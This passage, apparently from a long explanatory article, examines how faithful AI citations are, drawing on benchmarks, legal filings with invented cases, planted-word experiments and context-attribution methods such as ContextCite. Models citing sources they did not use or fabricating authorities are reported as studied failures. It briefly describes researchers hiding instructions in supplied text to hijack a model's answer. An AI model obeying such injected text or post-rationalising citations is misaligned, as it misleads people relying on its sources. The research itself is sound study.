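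The citations became less accurate when models were allowed to search more. As the researchers raised the limit on search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

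These percentages are probably too pessimistic, though. The judge had to fail a citation whenever it was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. And the judge considered each source separately, so A and B would both fail in the bridge example because neither confirms the whole sentence, and precision would drop from 60% to 20%. A model that searches more and combines more sources would lose points this way even if it combined them correctly.

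Results are better on other benchmarks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper cites another test, built from real requests to Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The audits use different questions, judges and counting rules, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate or used to show a trend since 2023, and comparisons between systems within one audit are more reliable.

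### Missing evidence and missing citations

A cited source may not support a statement because the system made the statement up, or because the system had the evidence and cited it badly. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in three open-source deep-research systems. Each system divides the work among agents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own tasks. Some search, some write notes, and one, the orchestrator, assembles the report.

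The researchers compared sampled sentences with the material given to the agent that wrote them. If nothing in that material fully supported a sentence, they called it a hallucination. Otherwise they checked the citations, because the agent might have relied on an uncited note or dropped some or all of a note's citations.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote notes from many search results made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. But 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose when the orchestrator wrote the reports. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator had evidence for the sentence but failed to pass on the right citations.

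Part of the problem is therefore fairly easy to fix. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of other agents' notes. Citation recall rose by about 5 percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall. The clinical models that quoted too little of their guidelines had a similar problem. In both cases, a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether a claim was badly cited or invented.

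### How automatic scoring goes wrong

The automated judges also make mistakes. ALCE's entailment model matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Hirsch and colleagues' method agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. In DeepTRACE, the correlation between the judge's and human annotators' verdicts on factual support was 0.62.

Errors of this size distort comparisons. Let p be the true share of supported statements, and suppose the judge is wrong about a share e of them, equally often in both directions. Then

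measured share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With e = 0.15, a system that really supports 95% of its statements scores 81.5%, and one that supports 60% scores 57%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 35 points to 24.5.

The judge's errors matter more for individual verdicts. Out of 2,000 statements from the better system, 100 lack support, and the judge catches 85 of them. It also wrongly flags 285 of the 1,900 supported statements, so more than three quarters of its warnings are false. An auditor can use such a judge to compare products but should not rely on it to decide whether a particular citation is bad.

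Even when the judge reads a source correctly, a yes-or-no verdict cannot record partial support. Source E, which was right about June and wrong about lorries, scores zero, the same as a page about another bridge. ALCE can also be stricter than human raters. If D had confirmed that the council was paying for the repairs without giving the sum, the human raters would have counted it as a useful second source, but ALCE would still have marked it irrelevant because C was enough without it.

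A developer can also raise the score by more than the citations improve. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall according to the entailment model. Recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the model's scoring but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by human scoring, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the model scored too high.

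Padding an answer can also raise its citation scores. Suppose the search assistant adds four obvious sentences about the bridge, such as which river it crosses, each with one accurate citation. Recall rises from 50% to 75% and precision from 60% to 78%, but the lorry driver gets the same bad information. At the extreme, a system can copy out the first passage it finds and cite it. Gao and colleagues found that this earns an almost perfect citation score, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

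These measures also do not penalise a system for leaving out evidence on the other side. In DeepTRACE, GPT-5 deep research had the best-supported statements, but its answers to 54.7% of the debate questions were one-sided. A system asked why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels can find a real source for every sentence without mentioning that the premise is disputed.

### Legal research tools

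Law is a harder test because a cited case must do more than address the right topic. The case must exist and still be good law, and the court must have actually decided the point for which the lawyer cites it.

Companies that sell legal research software promised that retrieving real documents would solve at least part of the hallucination problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that its approach avoided hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time.

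The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it gets the law wrong or cites a real authority for something that authority does not support. A tool can therefore link every citation to a real case and still hallucinate. The vendor's promise would be true if it meant only that the cases exist, and a lawyer who clicked the link to confirm that would be reassured.

The products have changed since 2024, so the rates are historical, but the distinction still matters when choosing a check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. The tool can flag an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the point. Checking whether a later court set the case aside requires a citator, a database that tracks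 how later decisions treated each case. Hicks also points to a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

### Invented cases in court filings

In the best-known failure, from 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited at least six nonexistent court decisions. After the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the passenger's lawyers had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

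*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, normally includes a decision only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. In some of the cases, nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The entry for the Avianca case also lists seven instances of misrepresented case law, which attracted far less attention than the invented material.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list kept by a barrister reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

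The numbers may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The counts for recent quarters could still rise as he finds more decisions. We also can't infer much from the fall about how often real cases are cited for the wrong point, since those errors are harder to notice and a lookup tool doesn't catch them.

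US lawyers are responsible for checking citations, whichever tool produced them. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing's legal claims. In the Avianca case, the judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The American Bar Association advises that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, but a product's reputation is no defense. In April 2026, a federal appeals court addressed errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool sold to lawyers, and warned that the risk remains even with trusted providers.

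Penalties vary. The legal data company Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. Where courts ordered payment, including of the other side's fees, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Several courts based the penalty partly on how the lawyer behaved after someone found the error. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It added that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI when they corrected the filing.

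Removing a fake citation does not repair the argument it supported. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted invented decisions but kept the statements of law that those decisions were supposed to support, and the court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off fabricated quotations but kept the false legal claims. Anyone who checked only the remaining citations and quotations would have had fewer problems to find after these changes, even though the legal claims remained.

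### An opponent with a motive to check

Citations work better in court than in a search engine largely because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check them. She may lose the case if a bad authority persuades the judge. She knows how to find and read the decision, and if it doesn't exist or doesn't support the point, she can tell the judge, who has the power to act. She may also recover the cost of checking. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that, because of fictitious citations, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 in legal costs.

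Citation scores miss one-sided selection of sources. If a legal brief cites only the cases that favor one side, the opposing lawyer can cite the others. A person reading a one-sided research report has nobody to do this for her, and she probably asked the question because she did not know the subject.

The protection is uneven even in court. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to find a case, and one who doesn't contest a filing has little reason to try. Reading every cited decision also takes far longer than checking that it exists, so an opponent will probably concentrate on the decisions that hurt her most. The database includes only filings that a court commented on, so it cannot show how many invented or misused cases got through. Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

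Most decisions covered by explanation laws have no such opponent. A borrower or a patient has good reason to look for a mistake in a refusal, but citations help her only if she can get the sources and find someone who can understand them.

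## Planting words to see whether a citation moves

To find out whether a model used the source it cites, researchers have begun to alter what the model reads. In one test, they copy a few words of the model's answer into a document that doesn't contain the answer, run the model again and see whether it now cites that document.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

The test comes from Wallat and colleagues, who also wrote the formal definition behind it. Suppose a model retrieves a set of documents A and makes a statement s, citing document a. The citation is faithful if

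- a is in A, so the model really received it,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

A fuller version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), applies the last two conditions to the claim behind the statement, because a model can attach a citation to something as short as a name. If a model answers "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the claim is that Weathers played that part, so a document that merely contains his name doesn't support it.

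The definition leaves open how to establish a causal effect, so Wallat and colleagues add two conditions for every faithful citation. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model must either change its statement or arrive at it another way, such as from a different document or from memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents must not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

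They tested only the second condition. The first is hard to test from outside, because a model that switches from the document to its memory may give the same answer as before. Both conditions are necessary, but a citation can meet them and still be unfaithful.

### Planting an actor's name in a speech by Nixon

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The questions were 1,444 real searches from the Natural Questions collection, which Wikipedia pages can answer. The experiment had four steps:

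1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and marks the words that each citation belongs to, typically about four word-pieces.
2. The researchers append the marked words to another document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words.

When asked about Apollo Creed, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as documents 1 and 2.

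They planted words in three kinds of document.

| Where the words went | Trials | Same words in the new answer | Altered document cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document retrieved for some other question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

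The rates exclude the roughly one-third of trials in which the new answer no longer contained the marked words. Excluding them is reasonable because they had no matching statement whose citations could be compared. Counting them as failures to attract a citation lowers the rates to 9%, 39% and 35%.

The 57% in the abstract is the share of altered documents that attracted a citation, although the abstract describes it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. Nobody measured how many of the model's original citations were unfaithful. In the Apollo Creed example, documents 1 and 2 kept their citations and may well have produced the answer.

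The researchers also checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answer. When they gave the model only the altered document, it produced the marked words again in 57 of the 273 cases in the middle row of the table. When they gave it only the documents it had originally cited, it did so in 111. Most of the altered documents therefore don't seem to have contained the claim. But 111 is also surprisingly low, and Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model's wording is unstable or that some of the original citations were unfaithful.

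### The Joker and a control without planting

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. The paper required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one.

The researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported the claim.

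A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the second term must be zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks the most probable next piece of text. For a passage brought in from another question, the researchers had to run the control, because the model might cite the new passage even without the four words. It did in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

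The control made a large difference when the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of runs, depending on the set of questions, which would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization without the control. But the researchers had chosen these passages because the answer cited them, so the rate without planting was 100%. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 runs, so the attributable rate was 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 percentage points, meaning that planting made citations of that passage less common.

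When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence the words came from, the attributable rate for these passages was positive again, at 10.6 to 19.7 points. The 55% in the earlier experiment doesn't have this fault, because Wallat and colleagues also looked only at citations for the marked words.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results concern retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 9.1% on QAMPARI (29 of 319) and 14.8% on HAGRID (64 of 433), all of which use Wikipedia passages. The rate was 2.9% (25 of 864) on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and produces longer answers. The results don't show which of these differences explains the lower rate.

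For this kind of passage the control subtracts nothing, so it does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Khan and Bhuyan used another model and kept the unstable answers in the count. Their rule of one citation per sentence probably matters too. Command R+ cited an average of three documents per statement, so it could add the altered document without dropping the right one.

### Search agents with a reward for correct answers

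Search agents are models that look up information in several steps before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and earned rewards when their final answer matched a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citing the source the agent had used.

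The table shows how often planted words moved the citation, in percent.

| Questions | Shared base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any set. R-Search did worse on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer.

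Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing" in citation faithfulness. That is too strong for a study of this size, which had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. Seven points is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than three quarters of its rate on QAMPARI. The study could easily have missed an agent's drop from 14% to 10%. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse.

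The agents also worked in an unfamiliar way, because the researchers switched off searching and supplied five passages to give every model the same evidence. Search-R1 then declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model. If it skipped the questions that were hardest to cite correctly, its rate looks better than it should. The study didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising an agent during training whenever its citation follows planted words, which is one of several ways to reward honest attribution directly.

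### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, rather than comparing outputs. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda.") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. They studied cases in which the model added a citation after its answer in the first run and ended the sentence without one in the second.

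They then used activation patching, which means copying some of the model's intermediate results from one run into the other. For each copy, they measured how far the model moved towards opening a square bracket, the start of a citation, instead of writing a full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's result into the run with the irrelevant document raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the component restores half of the tendency to cite.

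Many components contributed to the decision, and none controlled it alone. It was much easier to stop a citation by disturbing one component than to produce a citation by restoring one. An important early step was matching "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, replacing the model's intermediate results at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. The results at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may decide whether to cite through a shallow matching process that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

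They confirmed that the components they had found affect citations. When they reduced the output of the most important ones by 40%, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared and the answers became only slightly less accurate. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer. The same matching of names may help the model find "Kampala" in the document, in which case the citation would be more closely connected to the answer than it seems. They also worked mainly with one document at a time, so most of their evidence is about whether the model cites a document, not which of several it chooses.

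Matching by names would explain why planted words attracted more citations in relevant documents than in unrelated ones. Relevant documents already share names with the question, as the cartoon summary shares "Batman" and "Joker". For Command R+, the rates were 57% in relevant documents and 12% in unrelated ones. For the Qwen base model on Natural Questions, they were 14.0% and 10.8%. Van Dort and Heuss examined a different model, so this explanation is only plausible.

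### What a moved citation shows

The Joker example doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's claim that a citation that moves "was never evidence of where the answer came from". The model may have read about Ledger's role in passage 1, written its answer, and then cited whichever passage best matched the wording. Or it may have known the answer from training and chosen the citation in the same way. In both cases, it would have cited passage 1 at first and passage 4 after the planting. But in the first case, passage 1 did cause the answer, and the original citation meets all three conditions for faithfulness.

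A moved citation therefore shows how the model places its citations, but it doesn't show where the model got its answer. If four matching words are enough to move a citation, the model could have cited a passage whether or not it used that passage, so the citation isn't good evidence of use. The new citation of the cartoon is also wrong, because the summary doesn't support the claim about the film.

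Even the last point is open to some dispute. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and passage 4 now contained words from the answer, so they acknowledge that citing it could count as following the instruction. The original passage mentioned Batman telling Robin to look out for the Joker, and the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end. Someone reading quickly might combine the two into "Heath Ledger plays the Joker." Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could also have affected the rates.

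The test also misses one kind of unfaithful citation. A model that answers every question from memory and then carefully looks for a supporting passage would ignore Nixon's speech and the cartoon and pass every time, although all its citations are post-rationalized. A more capable model could therefore score better by reading more carefully, without relying any more on its sources.

The test also cannot detect a source that influenced the answer but was not cited. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), a study of agents that search networks of linked information, found that items an agent had visited but not cited could influence its answer.

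### Changing the fact instead

One can find out where an answer came from by making the documents contradict the model's memory, as in the earlier test that moved France's capital to Tokyo. This comes close to the first condition, which Wallat and colleagues did not test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

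Given passages with a changed date, one model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967. But when the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, it still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages. Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

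An oversight had roughly doubled the first results. The researchers had changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The size of the change matters too. The rate for the same Qwen model was 4.6% with dates two to five years from the truth and 16.3% with dates 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may have relied on the passage when the date was right, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence.

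The opposite error is potentially larger. The same Qwen model could produce the correct number for 220 of 425 claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. Abbas and colleagues count these as claims from the passages, which is right for the altered run. In the original run, however, the passages agreed with the model's memory, so the model could have given the same number without them. By the definition of decisive evidence, the passages were probably not decisive for about half of the claims, even though the model usually followed them when they conflicted with its memory. Researchers remove an individual source and run the model again to learn what that source contributed.

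### What a fact-checker needs

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it influenced the output. A fact-checker needs only the first kind. She can confirm that Heath Ledger played the Joker by reading the article about him, whether or not the model learned it there.

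On this view, developers might do well to add citations after the answer is finished, a practice Wallat and colleagues regard as unfaithful by design. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding or checking citations afterwards with writing them along with the text, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human judges found every claim supported in 78% of answers with citations added or checked afterwards, and in 69% of answers with citations written along with the text. On one set of long-answer questions, the best method that added or checked citations afterwards cited 75% of the relevant sources, against 37% for citing during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, including health care and law, but they did not measure whether any source caused an answer.

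Their recommendation makes sense if readers will check the sources. If a model answering from memory cited only itself or nothing, as Wallat and colleagues think it should, the fact-checker would lose a useful link. A product could instead keep the link and label it as confirmation found afterwards. Readers would then know where the link came from and could check the answer just as easily.

The planting experiments should also worry fact-checkers, because the moved citations pointed to passages that did not support the claim. A reader who opened the cartoon summary would probably notice the mismatch, but she would have wasted time and might not find the right article. Van Dort and Heuss warn that people could exploit knowledge of what triggers a citation. For example, a website owner might scatter likely answers through a page to get it cited.

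The fact-checker's view works less well when readers use a citation to decide how much to trust an answer without checking it. Wallat and colleagues want readers to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which makes sense only if the answer came from those sources. Worledge and colleagues add that finding a source that contradicts an answer does little to explain why the model gave that answer or how to correct the model.

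A supporting source is also not enough for someone who wants to change a decision, like the homeowner in the invented insurance case.

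## Removing sources to find which one caused the answer

In the homeowner's case, the system cited an inspector's report, but the denial depended on a record of earlier claims. An auditor can discover this without trusting the citation by removing one document, running the model again and checking whether a denial becomes less likely. Researchers call this kind of analysis context attribution when they apply it to the text a language model received.

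Asking the model what it depended on would take less computation than removing sources, but its answer may be wrong. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) identified words in prompts whose removal changed what four models wrote. When asked, the models often answered that removing those words would make no difference.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn. A source can be a document, a paragraph or a single sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source i as

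score = log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except i)

This is comprehensiveness for one source at a time, measured on a logarithmic scale. The model computes how probable the original answer is, word for word, given the shortened input, rather than writing a new answer. A source can therefore score highly because it supplied the answer's wording and not its substance. To avoid this, the auditor can score only the words that matter, such as "claim denied".

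With n sources, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with all the sources and one with each source removed. This can take hundreds of runs if each sentence counts as a source. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872.

AttriBoT combines several shortcuts that together can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. It reuses the model's computations for the text before the removed source, which the removal cannot affect. It can remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to measure the effect of each removal. For answers by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scores from models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88, respectively, with the large model's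 own scores.

The smaller model has probably memorised fewer facts than the large one, so it may need a document that the large model could have done without. An auditor can use the smaller model to shortlist documents, then repeat the important removals on the model that made the decision.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once and work out the effect of each from the combined results. Their method has six steps:

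1. Split the supplied text into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it.
3. Give the model the remaining text and record f, the probability of its original answer.
4. Convert f into log-odds, log(f ÷ (1 − f)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present.
6. Read the weights in the formula as the sources' scores.

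The formula is

log(f ÷ (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was not, and wᵢ is its score. The method uses log-odds because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

If there are fewer runs than sources, many sets of weights fit the results equally well. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a standard statistical method that minimises

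squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The penalty, λ, pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log d, so a much longer document requires only a few more runs.

In the experiments, 32 runs were enough. One context, about the weather in Antarctica, had 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the answer. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals to find those two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as producing the original response, but the same runs can be reused for every statement in that response.

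### How accurate the scores are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of accuracy. One, the top-k log-probability drop, removes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except the top k)

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. Exact leave-one-out always scores best when k is 1, because it selects the source whose removal causes the largest drop.

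The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests all the sources' scores together. Suppose sources A, B and C have scores of 5, 2 and 0. The original answer should then be more probable when the model reads only A (a total of 5) than when it reads B and C (a total of 2). Researchers add up the scores for many randomly chosen sets of sources, run the model on each set, and calculate the rank correlation between the totals and the actual probabilities of the original answer. A correlation of 1 means the method put all the sets in the right order.

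Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, report linear datamodeling scores for Llama-3-8B. ContextCite got 0.97 for questions about Wikipedia articles, 0.87 for questions that require several documents, and 0.94 for news summaries. AttriBoT got 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85. They also warn that each measure favors the methods that resemble it. ContextCite learns from random removals, and the linear datamodeling score tests it on more random removals. A high score shows that a method predicts the effects of removal well, but not that removal is the right thing to measure.

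A fairer test is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the supplied text to take control of the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini.

In one test, ContextCite appeared to fail but may have been right. The researchers had planted text in an article about the town of Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. ContextCite instead attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text.

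### Two notes about one allergy

The effect of removing a source is harder to interpret when sources repeat each other. Suppose a clinical model advises against penicillin, and two notes in the patient's file record the same allergy. The model gives this advice with probability 0.95 if it reads either note or both, and 0.10 if it reads neither.

Leave-one-out gives each note a score of log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0. Someone looking only at these scores would conclude that the allergy did not affect the advice.

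A linear fit over the four possible inputs, without ContextCite's penalty, gives a different result. The weight of each note is the average log-odds when it is present minus the average when it is absent:

2.94 − (2.94 − 2.20) ÷ 2 = 2.57

| Notes the model reads | Probability | Log-odds | Log-odds according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.23 |
| First only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.66 |
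| Second only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.66 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.91 |

The fit correctly shows that the notes mattered, but it gives the wrong value for all four inputs. The figure of 2.57 also doesn't match the effect of any edit to the file. Deleting one note changes the log-odds by 0, and deleting both changes them by 5.14.

The fit would give the same two weights if the advice required both notes, with a probability of 0.95 when both were present and 0.10 otherwise. Removing either note would then reverse the advice. The weights alone cannot show which situation applies, just as SHAP could not show whether the refused borrower would be approved if she paid off her cards.

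Researchers disagree about which scores duplicates should get. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating a statement should not make it look as though several independent sources agreed. Their method credits a source only with information that the other sources lack, so both allergy notes would get zero. In their own example, two people give the same directions to a café. Sengupta and colleagues want to credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, but their formula gives exact duplicates zero each.

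By contrast, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) regards leave-one-out's zeros as a failure and holds that identical contributors should share the credit equally. The Shapley value, the averaging rule behind SHAP, divides credit this way. Whichever allergy note comes first adds 5.14 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 2.57. *MaxShapley* (2025) points out that calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a result for every subset of the sources. With 20 sources, there are more than a million subsets.

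Equal shares make sense for dividing money, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes them for sharing revenue among the documents behind an AI summary. An auditor instead wants to know what the decision depended on. Here it depended on the allergy, which is recorded in two notes, so she should remove both together. She can then report that the allergy was decisive and that neither note was decisive by itself.

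The zeros from leave-one-out are still useful to the patient. If she isn't allergic to penicillin, she learns from them that correcting only one note will not change the advice, so she needs to get both corrected.

Relying on leave-one-out alone could also hide a forbidden cause. Suppose the city refuses a street-trading licence to an applicant whose place of birth appears on the form, in a copy of her passport and in a covering letter. Even if the model refused her because she was born abroad, an auditor who removes these documents one at a time may find that the decision never changes, because the other two still show where she was born.

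### How often documents repeat a fact

Duplicates are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 154 questions about long documents from a benchmark that marks where each answer can be found. For 19.5% of the questions, a needed fact also appeared elsewhere. That figure is based on Claude's labels, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that the true share was closer to a third. Duplicates were more common in financial reports, affecting 14 of 26 questions in a slightly larger sample.

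The researchers then hid the marked location of a fact, and afterwards every known copy too. They tested three small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on facts with copies. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden but became wrong when the copies were also hidden. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

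ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The marked passage got about a third of the score of a comparable passage without copies, but the scores of all the copies together came to about the usual total. An auditor can therefore add up the scores of passages that state the same fact, if she knows which ones they are. An automatic search by Yuan and colleagues missed nearly half of the pages with copies.

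Removing every copy does not show which one the model read. This rarely matters to the person affected, but it could matter to a regulator if one copy came from a file the organisation had no right to use.

### Answers the model already knows

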